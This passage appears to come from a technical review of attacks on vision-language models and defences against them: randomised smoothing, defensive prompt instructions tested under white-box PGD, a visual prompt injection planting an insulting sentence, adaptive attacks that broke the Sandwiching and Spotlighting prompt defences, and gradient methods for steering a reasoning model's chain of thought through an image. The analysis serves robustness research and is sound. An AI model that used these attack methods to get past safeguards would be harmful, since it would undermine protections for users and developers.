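Here xₙ is the vector of view n, zₘ is the vector of prompt m, and Tₙₘ is the share of view n that the method matches to prompt m. The method must match every view and every prompt in full. The full version also adds a term that spreads the matches out slightly. Suppose there are two views and two prompts. View 1 is at distances 0.2 and 0.6 from the prompts, and view 2 is at 0.7 and 0.3. The matching with the smallest average distance pairs view 1 with prompt 1 and view 2 with prompt 2, which gives 0.25,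 whereas averaging over all four pairs would give 0.45. For each class, the method adds the distance to confident views stored from earlier test images, then picks the class with the smallest total. An attacker who can submit many images might fill that store with confident mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 52.7% on attacked images, compared with 1.8% for undefended CLIP. Their method takes 1.76 seconds per image. The tables list the attack budget as 1.0, presumably meaning 1/255. The 1.8% is doubtful because the clean accuracies in that row match those Jang and colleagues report for a different network. Averaging the predictions over the views alone reached 51.6% in the same test, so the rest of the method added only about one percentage point.

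The 52.7% is not directly comparable with T-VSS's 45.8%, because Jang and colleagues used a longer attack with four times the budget. Both groups report results for R-TPT, an earlier method that adapts prompts. T-VSS beat R-TPT by 5.9 points in its own test and took 28% less time per image. Zhu and colleagues' method beat R-TPT by 2.2 points and took slightly longer.

Some of these scores show that the attack did not target the defence. On photographs of aircraft, T-VSS with the smaller CLIP model classified 20.3% of attacked images correctly but only 18.0% of clean ones. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to leave the image unaltered. On one dataset, Jang and colleagues found a larger gap for a rival defence, DBD, which scored 98.8% on attacked images and 90.4% on clean ones. A likely reason is that an untargeted attack pushes the vector away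 from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals the correct class. An attacker who knows this can avoid leaving such a clue.

Jang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which computed gradients through the random copies and the adaptation step. The table shows ViT-B/16's accuracy on attacked images. R-TPT adapts the text prompts, and TTP optimises a border around the image.

| Defence | Flowers, unaware (%) | Flowers, adaptive (%) | Textures, unaware (%) | Textures, adaptive (%) |
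|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 44.6 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 2.1 |
| TTP | 47.2 | 0.9 | 36.0 | 1.3 |
| T-VSS | 50.6 | 4.0 | 37.4 | 7.2 |

T-VSS came first in every column, but its lead has little practical value against the adaptive attacker. The attack estimated each gradient from only one run of the defence, so averaging over more runs might lower the scores further. With the smaller CLIP model, T-VSS kept 40.1% on flowers and 26.7% on textures, but Jang and colleagues' other tests of that model allowed changes of only 1/255.

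In their main tests, Zhu and colleagues attacked only undefended CLIP, a setting they call white-box. Their method, like R-TPT, adapts prompts over 64 views, and the collapse in R-TPT's accuracy is a reason to expect a large drop here too.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Noise can also support a proof that covers every attacker, including one who knows the defence completely. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label becomes the answer. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no perturbation δ with a Euclidean length below

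R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

The proof works because the clouds of noisy copies around x and x + δ overlap. An attacker gains most from the shift if the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ. Even then, the winner's probability falls only to

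Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. No property of the classifier enters the argument, so it holds for any network, however the attacker searches.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.25 would lower the winner's probability from 99% to about 91%. But a 336×336 colour image has 338,688 values, and an attacker who changes all of them by the same amount ε produces a perturbation of length ε·√338,688, or about 582ε. The guarantee therefore covers only

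ε ≤ 0.58/582 ≈ 0.001 ≈ 0.25/255

which is a quarter of one brightness level. It does cover larger changes to fewer values, such as 4/255 on about 1,370 values, or 0.4% of the image.

A guarantee against changes of up to 4/255 in every pixel value would need a radius of about 9.1. At p = 0.99, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be about 3.9, nearly four times the range from black to white. No model could recognise the picture through that much noise. The noise that protected LLaVA in Malik and colleagues' tests therefore gives no useful guarantee at the budgets they used.

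DiffCAP has a similar theorem, which states that after enough noise is added, an attacked image most often gets its original label, provided that the clean image would get that label under the same noise. Fu and colleagues require this condition to hold at every noise level in the schedule. By the end of the schedule, the original pixel values are scaled down to less than 1% of their size and combined with full-strength noise, so ordinary photographs could hardly meet the condition. The theorem also applies to the noisy image, but the VLM answers from the cleaned one.

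A guarantee takes far more computation than one noisy run, because the defender doesn't know p exactly and has to estimate it from samples. To establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the defender needs 688 noisy copies that all receive the same label. For a VLM, this requires running the whole model 688 times for each question.

### Why free-form answers are harder to certify

Voting works when many of the noisy copies produce the same answer. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so one label can easily win 99% of the votes. But if a VLM describes 688 noisy copies of a photograph, it may write 688 different sentences, many of them correct. No sentence then comes near half of the votes, so the formula gives no guarantee.

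Fu and colleagues point out that a VLM becomes a classifier if the prompt lists the permitted answers. The proof then also applies to a reasoning model, because the classifier in the formula can be any procedure that outputs a label, including a long chain of thought. For open questions, a second program could sort the answers into groups, so that "two" and "There are 2" count as the same vote. The guarantee would then cover the group rather than the exact wording, and would be only as reliable as the sorting.

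The defender could also certify the text one token at a time, because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary. The guarantee for the whole text is then only as strong as the guarantee for its least certain token. If the model is evenly split between "a" and "the" for one token, p is about one half and the radius is about zero, even though the choice doesn't matter. At 688 runs per token, a 300-token answer would take more than 200,000 runs.

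Chains of thought make this worse because they contain many such choices. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, and each has a 97% chance of staying the same under noise, independently of the others. The whole chain stays the same only 54% of the time, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius falls from 0.47 for a single step to about 0.03. A defender can avoid this by certifying only the final answer, but the guarantee then doesn't cover attacks that seek harmful content in the reasoning itself.

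## Defensive instructions under white-box attack

A developer can add an instruction to the prompt, such as a warning that someone may have altered the image, instead of changing the image with noise or cleaning. In OpenAI's text experiments, an instruction to ignore a marked passage often worked, and it worked better when the model reasoned for longer. But in those experiments the model could read the instruction and find the passage it referred to, whereas an image attack corrupts the input that the instruction is about.

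McDonald and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested defensive instructions against an attacker who had the model's weights. They compared ordinary LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA with a FARE encoder fine-tuned at 2/255, and Δ²LLaVA, which was trained throughout on images attacked at 8/255. The attacker computed gradients with the instruction already in the prompt, so the attacks accounted for the defence.

### The hypothesis and what would count against it

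McDonald and colleagues use the term "security specification" for an instruction to disregard the attacker's contribution. It can be explicit, as in a prompt, or learned in training, such as the rule that tiny changes to a picture should not change its label. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) is that inference-time defences help more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked data.

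The reasoning is that a specification protects a model only if the model can apply it to the attacked image. Attacked images produce vectors unlike those in ordinary training, and a model that misreads an image badly enough may also stop following the prompt. Better wording or more computation would not help in that case. An adversarially trained VLM has been trained on attacked images and on instructions, but probably never on an instruction about an attack. The hypothesis therefore relies on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

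RICH therefore predicts that robust models gain more from the same instruction than fragile ones do, so that the gap between them widens. Three results would count against it:

- The instruction helps every model about equally.
- Adding more defensive text keeps the models in the same order without widening the gaps.
- A smaller perturbation budget, which brings attacked images closer to the training data, does not let the less robust models benefit.

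The hypothesis is hard to test more precisely because nobody has defined how to measure the distance between an attacked image and a training set. McDonald and colleagues use the amount of adversarial training and the size of ε as stand-ins. One of their three models, Δ²LLaVA, also has a larger encoder than the other two and was trained on different images, so differences between the models' results may not come from robustness.

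### An instruction against text in the picture

One experiment combined a visual prompt injection with a PGD attack. The injection was the text "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore." printed on a photograph of baseball players. PGD then changed the image by up to 16/255 over 300 steps to make the model write that text.

The undefended prompt was only a request to describe the image. The defensive prompt contained instructions to be cautious, to let no text in the image influence the answer, and to describe only the parts that are not text.

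The researchers also wrote the start of the reply themselves. It described the players' matching blue jerseys and caps, so the model could satisfy the instruction just by stopping there. They measured the attacker's loss,

ℓ = −log P(t | d, x + δ, p)

where t is the attacker's sentence, d is the pre-filled description, x + δ is the attacked image and p is the prompt. A higher loss means that the model is less likely to write the sentence. In a control, they replaced the description with the same number of random tokens. Each figure in the table is the average of two runs.

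| Model | Pre-filled text | Step 100, no instruction | Step 100, instruction | Step 300, no instruction | Step 300, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Description | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| LLaVA | Random tokens | 7.6 | 4.8 | 6.2 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | Description | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| FARE | Random tokens | 7.9 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA | Description | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |
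| Δ²LLaVA | Random tokens | 11.4 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

With the description in place, the instruction raised Δ²LLaVA's loss at step 300 from 12.4 to 21.1. If the loss is a sum over the sentence's tokens, the probability of the sentence fell from about 4 in a million to 7 in ten billion. The instruction raised FARE's loss by 1.8 at step 100 but by only 0.2 at step 300, so it seems to have slowed that attack without stopping it. Ordinary LLaVA did worse with the instruction than without.

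The three models rank in the order RICH predicts, but the instruction did not prevent any successful attacks. The attacks on Δ²LLaVA and FARE failed with or without it, and only LLaVA's outcome changed, for the worse. Even that change is uncertain, because one of the two attacks on LLaVA without the instruction nearly succeeded as well. Those two runs had a mean loss of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.6, which puts them at roughly 0.2 and 3.8. The experiment also used only one photograph and one target sentence.

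### What the pre-filled answer contributed

Δ²LLaVA's gain depended almost entirely on the pre-filled description. The instruction added no robustness to any of the three models when they had to write their replies from the beginning. It raised Δ²LLaVA's loss by 8.7 with the description pre-filled, but by only 1.0 when random tokens replaced the description.

In McDonald and colleagues' explanation, the model can either stop when the description ends, having done everything the prompt asked, or continue with the attacker's sentence. The instruction makes the end marker more probable, which leaves less probability for the attacker's sentence. After a string of random tokens, by contrast, stopping would leave the request unfulfilled. They take the weak result with random tokens as evidence that Δ²LLaVA was following the instruction, since if longer text alone were responsible, random tokens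 should have had a similar effect.

That reading is reasonable for Δ²LLaVA but does not fit FARE well. With random tokens, the instruction raised FARE's loss at step 300 by 1.8. This was a larger increase than FARE had with the correct description, and larger than Δ²LLaVA had with random tokens. Each condition had two runs, so this could be noise.

The two prompts also set different tasks. A model asked only to describe an image may properly mention the words printed on it, but the defensive prompt rules this out. Part of the 8.7 may therefore come from the narrower task rather than from resistance to an attack. Running both prompts on the unperturbed photograph would show how large that part is.

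The defensive instruction gave no measurable protection, even to the most robust model, when the model's reply started empty. This result is more informative for developers than the one with a pre-filled description, because replies to users' questions normally start empty and nobody can pre-fill a correct description of an image that the model has not yet described.

### Repeating the instruction

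The other white-box experiment tested whether more defensive text gives more protection. The model had to name the shape of a ball in one word, and the target answer for the PGD attack was "Cube". The defensive prompt told the model to trust the text over the image if the two conflicted, and then stated, "A round soccer ball sits in the grass." The researchers repeated that statement K times. At K = 0, the prompt contained neither the instruction nor the statement.

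Repetition is a crude way to use inference-time compute. The model processes a longer prompt but does no extra reasoning, because none of these LLaVA models is a reasoning model. McDonald and colleagues point out that a longer prompt has the advantage of not exposing a longer chain of thought, so it avoids the inverse scaling law that Wu and colleagues found.

They ran the attack on four pictures (a ball, a speed-limit sign, an iPod and a sea urchin) and asked about the shape, colour and texture of each, which gave 12 settings. Each attack ran for up to 100 PGD steps. The table shows the average number of steps before the model gave the attacker's answer. For the columns marked "generic", they replaced the object's name in the question with the word "object" and ran every setting twice.

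| Model and budget | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | Generic, K = 0 | Generic, K = 1 | Generic, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| FARE, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 17.8 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA, 16/255 | No success | No success | No success | 98.6 | No success | No success |
| LLaVA, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| FARE, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
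| Δ²LLaVA, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 13.8 | 39.7 | 61.1 |

At 64/255, the attack on Δ²LLaVA needed 25.4 steps without the defence and 63.2 with five repetitions of it. The attack on ordinary LLaVA needed 6.2 and 7.4. FARE gained little at 64/255 but more at 16/255, where the average number of steps rose from 18.8 to 27.2. McDonald and colleagues take this as support for the prediction about smaller budgets.

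Counting steps favours RICH somewhat, though. Suppose the attacker must lower the loss by L without the instruction and by L + c with it, and each PGD step lowers it by r. The attack then takes

T = (L + c)/r

steps, and the instruction adds c/r of them. A robust model has a small r, so it gains more steps even if c is the same for every model. With L = 6 and c = 1.2, a fragile model with r = 1 goes from 6 steps to 7.2, and a robust one with r = 0.25 goes from 24 to 28.8. The instruction did equally well in both cases, yet the gap in steps widened.

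Proportional changes avoid this problem, since both models in the example gain 20%. Δ²LLaVA still stands out by this measure, with its average rising about 150% at 64/255, against 19% for LLaVA. The evidence from FARE is much weaker, because it gained 45% at 16/255 and 37% at 64/255, hardly a difference given standard errors of about seven steps at the smaller budget. In the generic version, FARE's gain shrank from 76% at the smaller budget to 11% at the larger one, but LLaVA gained 63% at 64/255, so the least robust model gained more than FARE, which is in the middle. This experiment's support for RICH therefore comes mostly from Δ²LLaVA.

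The evidence that the instruction helps is also stronger than the evidence that repeating it helps. About two-thirds of Δ²LLaVA's gain came at K = 1, when the instruction and the correct answer first appeared. Four more repetitions added 12.4 steps, with a standard error of eight to ten steps on each average. In the generic version, the same four repetitions added 21.4 steps, so repetition probably had some effect, but that effect levelled off quickly.

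### The text contains the answer

This defence could not work outside the experiment, because the prompt repeats the correct answer to the question, and a developer who already knew that the ball was round would not need to ask the model. The prompt also tells the model to trust the text over the picture, so a model that ignored the picture completely would be perfectly robust and appear to follow instructions very well. In real use, this rule would let anyone able to insert a false statement into the prompt override a genuine image.

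The test is useful because it measures whether text can still influence the answer after an attack has altered the picture. Text clearly could influence Δ²LLaVA's answers, but it had little effect on ordinary LLaVA's. McDonald and colleagues also report that ordinary LLaVA's attention was less focused on the object named in the prompt, which fits their view that an attack disrupts instruction-following. But the three models may also differ in how strongly they favour text over pictures in general. Showing each model an unaltered picture of a cube with the claim that it is round would separate that tendency from any effect of the attack.

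In a further control, McDonald and colleagues replaced the repeated statement with random tokens. They report that the benefit was much smaller and less steady, and conclude that the content of the text matters. They ran this control twice, on one picture with one question. At 64/255, Δ²LLaVA averaged 15.5 steps without added text, 27.5 with one block of random tokens, 37.5 with two, 18.0 with three and 27.5 with five. FARE and LLaVA showed no benefit.

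One block of random text delayed the attack on Δ²LLaVA by 12 steps, while the correct statement delayed it by about 25 steps on average across the 12 settings. The content probably matters, but the control is too small to show how much. The instruction to defer to the text may also have stayed in place, which would have given the model a reason to distrust the picture even when the text was random.

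### How hard the attacker tried

McDonald and colleagues used a PGD step size of 0.1 in both experiments but did not state the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, each step is larger than the whole budget of 16/255, or 0.063. The first step then takes an unchanged pixel value straight to the limit. If its gradient later changes sign, one step moves the change from +16/255 to about −9.5/255, and another in the same direction takes it to −16/255. Except in pixels near pure black or white, every change after the first step is one of four values, ±16/255 or ±9.5/255, so the attacker cannot make the fine adjustments that a smaller step allows.

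The pixel values may also have been on another scale. CLIP's usual preprocessing divides the colour values by about 0.27, so a step of 0.1 after that division would be roughly 7/255 in the original picture, which is large but workable. The values cannot have run from 0 to 255, because 100 steps of 0.1 would then change a pixel by at most 10 levels, too little to produce the visible changes that the researchers show at 64/255.

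An attack can stall if its step size is too large. In the injection experiment, Δ²LLaVA's loss with the instruction barely fell between step 100 (21.2) and step 300 (21.1). The model may be very robust, or PGD may have kept overshooting. APGD, which adjusts its own step size, would help to distinguish these explanations. The step size was the same with and without the instruction, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the losses are a poor guide to what a careful attacker could reach.

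One hundred steps is also short for an attack. Malik and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 10,000 steps, and Schlarmann and colleagues had found that even 500 were too few to break undefended LLaVA reliably. An attack that fails after 100 steps may succeed with more.

Many of the attacks succeeded even then. The researchers appear to have counted each failed attack as 100 steps. In the generic version, Δ²LLaVA's average of 98.6 at 16/255 has a standard error of 1.4, which is what 24 runs would produce if one succeeded at around step 66 and the rest counted as 100. If the main experiment used the same rule, its average of 63.2 steps and standard error of 8.4 allow at most four failures in 12, so at least eight attacks would have succeeded within 100 steps against the most robust model with five repetitions of the correct answer.

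The defence therefore delayed most of these attacks without preventing them. The average delay was 38 steps, which adds very little computation for the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should not artificially limit the attacker's computation, and that a defence is not secure in the way that cryptography is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

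"The Attacker Moves Second" reports attacks on 12 defences for text models, including two that use defensive prompts. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but an adaptive search, in which a language model kept rewriting the most successful attacks, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step that the user's request required, so repeating the request did not help.

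Nasr and colleagues did not test images, and they saw no difference between the attacks that worked with defensive prompts and those that worked without them. In McDonald and colleagues' experiment, however, a successful attack on ordinary LLaVA looked like noise over an intact ball, while on Δ²LLaVA the ball itself began to look like a cube. With the defensive text in the prompt, the ball looked more convincingly like a cube before the attack succeeded.

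This is the most interesting result of the experiment, because a person may notice an attack that has to paint a cube into the picture. It is also a consequence of the 64/255 budget, which lets a pixel value move by a quarter of the range from black to white, far more than the ε limits normally used as a proxy for invisibility. At 16/255, Δ²LLaVA almost never gave the attacker's answer, with or without the instruction. Much longer attacks by Wang, Xie and colleagues at that budget, with no defensive prompt, had also rarely succeeded. For this model, the instruction's effect on attack success therefore showed up only where the attack was visible. Because the prompt instructed the model to believe the text over the picture, "round" was still the required answer even when the ball looked like a cube.

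### General warnings under a stronger attack

A warning that does not give the model the answer is closer to what a developer could use. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tested several such warnings on LLaVA. Before asking for a caption, they told the model either that the image might be adversarially perturbed or that it definitely was. For comparison, they started the prompt with a random sentence or a meaningless string of characters. The attacks included single APGD with 100 iterations.

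Warning the model that an attack was possible helped substantially more than stating that there was one. Random text helped about as much as the warning about a possible attack. In question answering, just rephrasing the question also improved accuracy, but that warning worked best.

If a random string works nearly as well as a warning, the model is probably not acting on the warning. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more closely to their inputs when the relationship between the parts is unclear. A simpler explanation is that the attacker optimised the image for the original prompt, so any change of wording makes the image less effective. Random noise in the image helps for much the same reason. If this explanation is right, an attacker who included the new prompt in the optimisation would remove most of the benefit.

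Malik and colleagues repeated the captioning test with a stronger attack, APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. They tested two warnings, a random string, and a random sentence about clouds. The added text improved LLaVA with ordinary CLIP only marginally, but it brought additional gains to their two models built on the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L. They conclude that defensive prompts can complement a robust encoder but cannot replace one.

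This broadly agrees with RICH and comes from a separate group using different models, different prompts and a much stronger attack, but it is weaker support for the mechanism. Malik and colleagues describe the gains for all four kinds of text together, and two of the four contain no instruction. A robust model may have more correct information left in its image vectors, so anything that disrupts the attack would recover more of it. Robust models would then gain more from added text even if they understood none of it.

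A stronger language model does not seem to substitute for a better encoder either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared LLaVA with 7 and 13 billion parameters, both using the same CLIP encoder, under APGD at 8/255. The larger model scored higher on VQAv2 (33.6% against 26.7%) but lower on COCO captions (7.0 against 12.5). If following instructions on attacked images depended mainly on the language model's ability, the larger version should have had a clearer lead. McDonald and colleagues advise developers to combine defences applied in training with those applied at inference. Because adversarial training lowers performance on ordinary images, they recommend it mainly for models used in security applications.

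Malik and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the modified prompts could design images to bypass them, so the attacker in their own test apparently did not know the prompt, although the attack was strong. McDonald and colleagues gave the attacker the prompt but used only a short, coarse attack. A combined test would optimise the APGD-Ensemble attack with the warning in the prompt, on a model with a robust encoder, and count how many answers stayed correct. It should repeat this with random text of the same length, also known to the attacker, in place of the warning. If the warning still did better than the random text, the model would probably be following the warning.

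## A reasoning model with a robust vision encoder

None of the LLaVA models in those tests had learned to reason at length, so McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model that combines a vision encoder with gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model for text. They made its encoder robust with FARE and describe the result as the first adversarially robust reasoning VLM. Longer reasoning significantly improved the robust model's accuracy on Attack-Bard, but the original model gained little. All the images in this test came from attacks on other models, so nobody yet knows how the robust model would do against an attacker who uses its gradients.

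### The training recipe

McDonald and colleagues ran FARE for 9,000 iterations on four H100 graphics processors, with two PGD steps per iteration, and left the language model unchanged. Schlarmann and colleagues' original recipe, which already needed little compute, used ten steps per iteration and about 20,000 iterations.

The team also added a separate loss for unaltered images, with a weight of 0.5. The original FARE loss preserves the vectors for these images only indirectly. The explicit term keeps them closer to the vectors the language model was trained on, but may reduce robustness.

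Using only two attack steps raises the suspicion of gradient masking. The Attack-Bard result partly eases this concern. Gradient masking does not stop transferred images, which are made without the target's gradients, so an encoder that performs better on them has changed in some way beyond masking its gradients. The result does not show how many harmful images remain.

McDonald and colleagues trained several variants, some with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and one with 12/255. Their main graph shows the 12/255 run at 4,500 iterations, halfway through training. Choosing a checkpoint is normal practice, but if they chose this one by its score on the same 200 images, the graph somewhat overstates what the recipe achieves.

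### Forcing the model to reason for longer

Budget forcing controlled the length of the reasoning by setting a minimum number of tokens, up to thousands per image. The two versions of the model therefore had the same opportunity to reason, and neither could stop early on images that seemed easy.

The paper plots accuracy against reasoning length without giving the values. As the reasoning budget grows, accuracy on attacked images rises little with the original encoder but significantly with the robust one. Both setups use the same language model, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between the three LLaVA models, whose encoders and training data differ in several ways.

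A token budget measures how much the model writes, and not all of that text is reasoning. *Well Formed Ill Grounded*, a blog post by researchers at Johns Hopkins and other institutions, compares a preview release of the same gpt-oss model with a sibling built on Qwen3. The researchers had to remove repetition loops and malformed answers from the outputs before analysing accuracy and reasoning length. Forcing a model past its natural stopping point could plausibly produce more such loops. If the original InternVL looped more often on attacked pictures than the robust one did, its flat curve would partly reflect wasted tokens. Counting the loops at each budget would show whether it did.

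### Why some variants gained little

The variants trained at 4/255 gained little from longer reasoning. RICH's explanation is that Attack-Bard allows changes of 16/255, four times the limit used to train those encoders, so the attacked images still produce unfamiliar vectors and the language model has little reliable information to reason about. Training at 12/255 exposes an encoder to changes nearly as large as those in the test.

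The training budget cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaVA's FARE encoder was trained at only 2/255 and the model still gained almost 10 points from chain of thought on the same attacked images. Its encoder was trained against a longer attack and for more iterations, which may have made up for the smaller budget. The comparisons also differ, since LLaVA went from no reasoning to a short description, while InternVL went from shorter to longer reasoning. If most of the benefit comes from the first few sentences, InternVL had less to gain because it was already writing them.

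### Chain of thought on Attack-Bard

The LLaVA results come from a simpler experiment with published figures. McDonald and colleagues asked five models not trained to reason to label the 200 Attack-Bard images and their clean originals. In the direct version, the model had to reply with only the number of a label, within 5 tokens. In the chain-of-thought version, it had to reflect on the image, describe it in detail and then give the number, within 500 tokens, so its "reasoning" was mostly a description of the picture.

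The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels, the correct one and 29 drawn at random. The two larger models, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, which made their clean accuracy roughly equal to that of the smaller models.

| Model | Clean, direct (%) | Clean, chain of thought (%) | Attacked, direct (%) | Attacked, chain of thought (%) | p-value, attacked |
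|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 0.042 |
| FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 0.0046 |
| Δ²LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 0.0045 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 0.013 |

On attacked images, chain of thought added 9.5 points for FARE and 11 for Δ²LLaVA, but only 6.5 for ordinary LLaVA, 5 for Qwen and half a point for Llama. Model size was no substitute for a robust encoder. Qwen has about ten times as many parameters as LLaVA, and even with chain of thought it was almost 50 points worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones. (Its 18% cannot be set directly against LLaVA's 44.5%, because a choice from 1,000 labels is much harder than a choice from 30.)

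The table also shows that chain of thought did not narrow the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, as it would have if reasoning repaired the damage from an attack. For FARE, the gap was 5.5 points with or without chain of thought. For LLaVA, it grew from 31.5 to 37.5 points, and it also grew for both large models. Δ²LLaVA had no gap to narrow, since it scored 62.0% on both sets when it answered directly.

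The robust encoders kept the attacked images readable, and chain of thought then helped with them about as much as with clean images. Reasoning is therefore a general improvement that survives the attack rather than a defence against it, though it is still useful because users get more correct answers. The same explanation would account for the robust InternVL's curve on attacked images if longer reasoning raised its accuracy by as much on the clean originals.

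### What the statistics can support

McDonald and colleagues judged each gain with McNemar's test, at a threshold of 0.01. The test ignores every image on which the model was right both times or wrong both times. If chain of thought corrected b answers and spoiled c others, the usual statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a large value means that the imbalance is unlikely to be chance. LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points is 13 images. A p-value of 0.042 then implies about 41 changed answers, with 27 corrected and 14 spoiled, since 13²/41 is about 4.1. By the same calculation, chain of thought corrected about 32 answers and spoiled 13 for FARE, and corrected about 41 and spoiled 19 for Δ²LLaVA. So even in the most robust model, writing a description first turned a good many right answers into wrong ones.

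The paper concludes that only the robust models benefit significantly on attacked images, but this depends on its significance threshold of 0.01. At the more common 0.05, LLaVA's and Qwen's gains would also be significant, and only Llama's would not. The 0.01 threshold is defensible because the two tables contain ten comparisons, and a looser threshold would produce more false positives. But at 0.01, Llama's gain on clean images (p = 0.019) is not significant either, although the paper describes all the models as benefiting there.

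A larger problem is that RICH makes a claim about the difference between models, and no test in the paper measures that difference. One gain can pass a threshold and another narrowly miss it when the two are practically the same size. The counts above give standard errors of roughly 3.2 points for LLaVA's gain, 3.3 for FARE's and 3.8 for Δ²LLaVA's. If the gains are independent, the comparison looks like this:

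- FARE gained 3.0 points more than LLaVA, with a standard error of about 4.6.
- Δ²LLaVA gained 4.5 points more than LLaVA, with a standard error of about 4.9.

Both differences are smaller than their standard errors. All the models were tested on the same images, so the true uncertainty may be a little smaller, but not enough to change the conclusion. An experimenter would need about 1,900 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 4.5 points at the 0.05 level.

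The pattern across models is better evidence than any single pair. In all three models without a robust encoder, chain of thought helped less on attacked images than on clean ones, by 4.5 to 6 points, while in the two models with one, the benefit did not shrink. The average drop in the first three models is about 2.5 standard errors, again assuming independence, but the difference between the two groups is only about 1.4 standard errors.

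The results also favour RICH when measured by the share of errors removed instead of points gained. On attacked images, chain of thought removed a net 10% or so of LLaVA's errors, 22% of FARE's and 29% of Δ²LLaVA's. Ordinary LLaVA corrected the smallest share even though it had the most errors to correct, whereas on clean images it had corrected 41%. The hypothesis is probably right about these images, but 200 are too few to show it for each model separately.

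### The combination nobody has tested

McDonald and colleagues attacked LLaVA models with full access to the weights, but those models had not been trained to reason. They also tested a reasoning model with a robust encoder, using adversarial images made with other models. They did not test a white-box attack on a reasoning model with a robust encoder.

They argue that the two halves can be joined because neither reinforcement learning nor long reasoning is critical to the effect, so what holds for a repeated instruction in LLaVA's prompt should also hold for a long chain of thought in InternVL. If so, white-box tests on simple models provide some evidence about complicated ones. But a repeated instruction is fixed text that the attacker cannot change, while the model writes its chain of thought in response to the attacked image. An attacker can therefore try to change the chain of thought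 through the image.

Transferred images are also an especially weak test of a robust encoder. Malik and colleagues found that these images did almost no harm to a LLaVA with AdvXL-G, and Δ²LLaVA fits the same pattern, scoring the same on clean and attacked Attack-Bard images. InternVL's significant gain comes from a setting in which the robust encoder may already have removed most of the threat.

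### Gradients through sampled text

A white-box attack on a reasoning model is harder to build than one on a classifier, because the model's own sampled text stands between the image and the answer. Let a* be the wrong answer that the attacker wants and r a chain of thought. The attacker wants to raise

J(δ) = Σᵣ P(r | x + δ, p) · P(a* | r, x + δ, p)

which is the probability of a* over all the chains the model might write. Both factors depend on the pixels, so the product rule gives the gradient two parts:

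∇J = E[ ∇P(a* | r, x + δ, p) + P(a* | r, x + δ, p) · ∇log P(r | x + δ, p) ]

where E is the average over chains that the model writes for the attacked image. The first part measures how the pixels affect the answer once the chain is written. Ordinary backpropagation computes it. The second measures how the pixels affect which chains the model writes, and it gives more weight to chains that lead to a*. Backpropagation through a finished chain misses this part, because picking a token is a discrete choice with no derivative.

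An evaluator who computes only the first part could introduce an unintended form of gradient masking and report that a model is robust only because the attack was not optimised to steer its reasoning.

The average resembles expectation over transformation (EOT). A defence that adds noise draws it from a fixed distribution, so the attacker can average ordinary gradients, but here the attacked image changes the distribution of chains. The second term accounts for that change.

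Estimating that term takes many samples. If 1% of chains currently end in a*, a batch of 100 contains one success on average, but 37% of batches contain none and give the attacker almost no information about how to make success more likely. At 4,000 tokens per chain, one PGD step requires 400,000 generated tokens, so 100 steps on each of 200 images would require 8 billion.

Attackers can reduce the amount of sampling they need. They can begin with an attack that takes little compute and makes the wrong answer fairly common, then use sampling only to refine it. Reinforcement learning may also help them. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that it tends to narrow the range of outputs a model produces. If a model's reasoning chains resemble one another, attackers need fewer samples to get a good average.

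### Going around the sampling

The attacker can also avoid sampling by choosing a misleading chain r* in advance and maximising log P(r*, a* | x + δ, p). The model then processes the whole text in one pass, and every token contributes an exact gradient. OpenAI's soft-token attack on o1-style models worked in much the same way.

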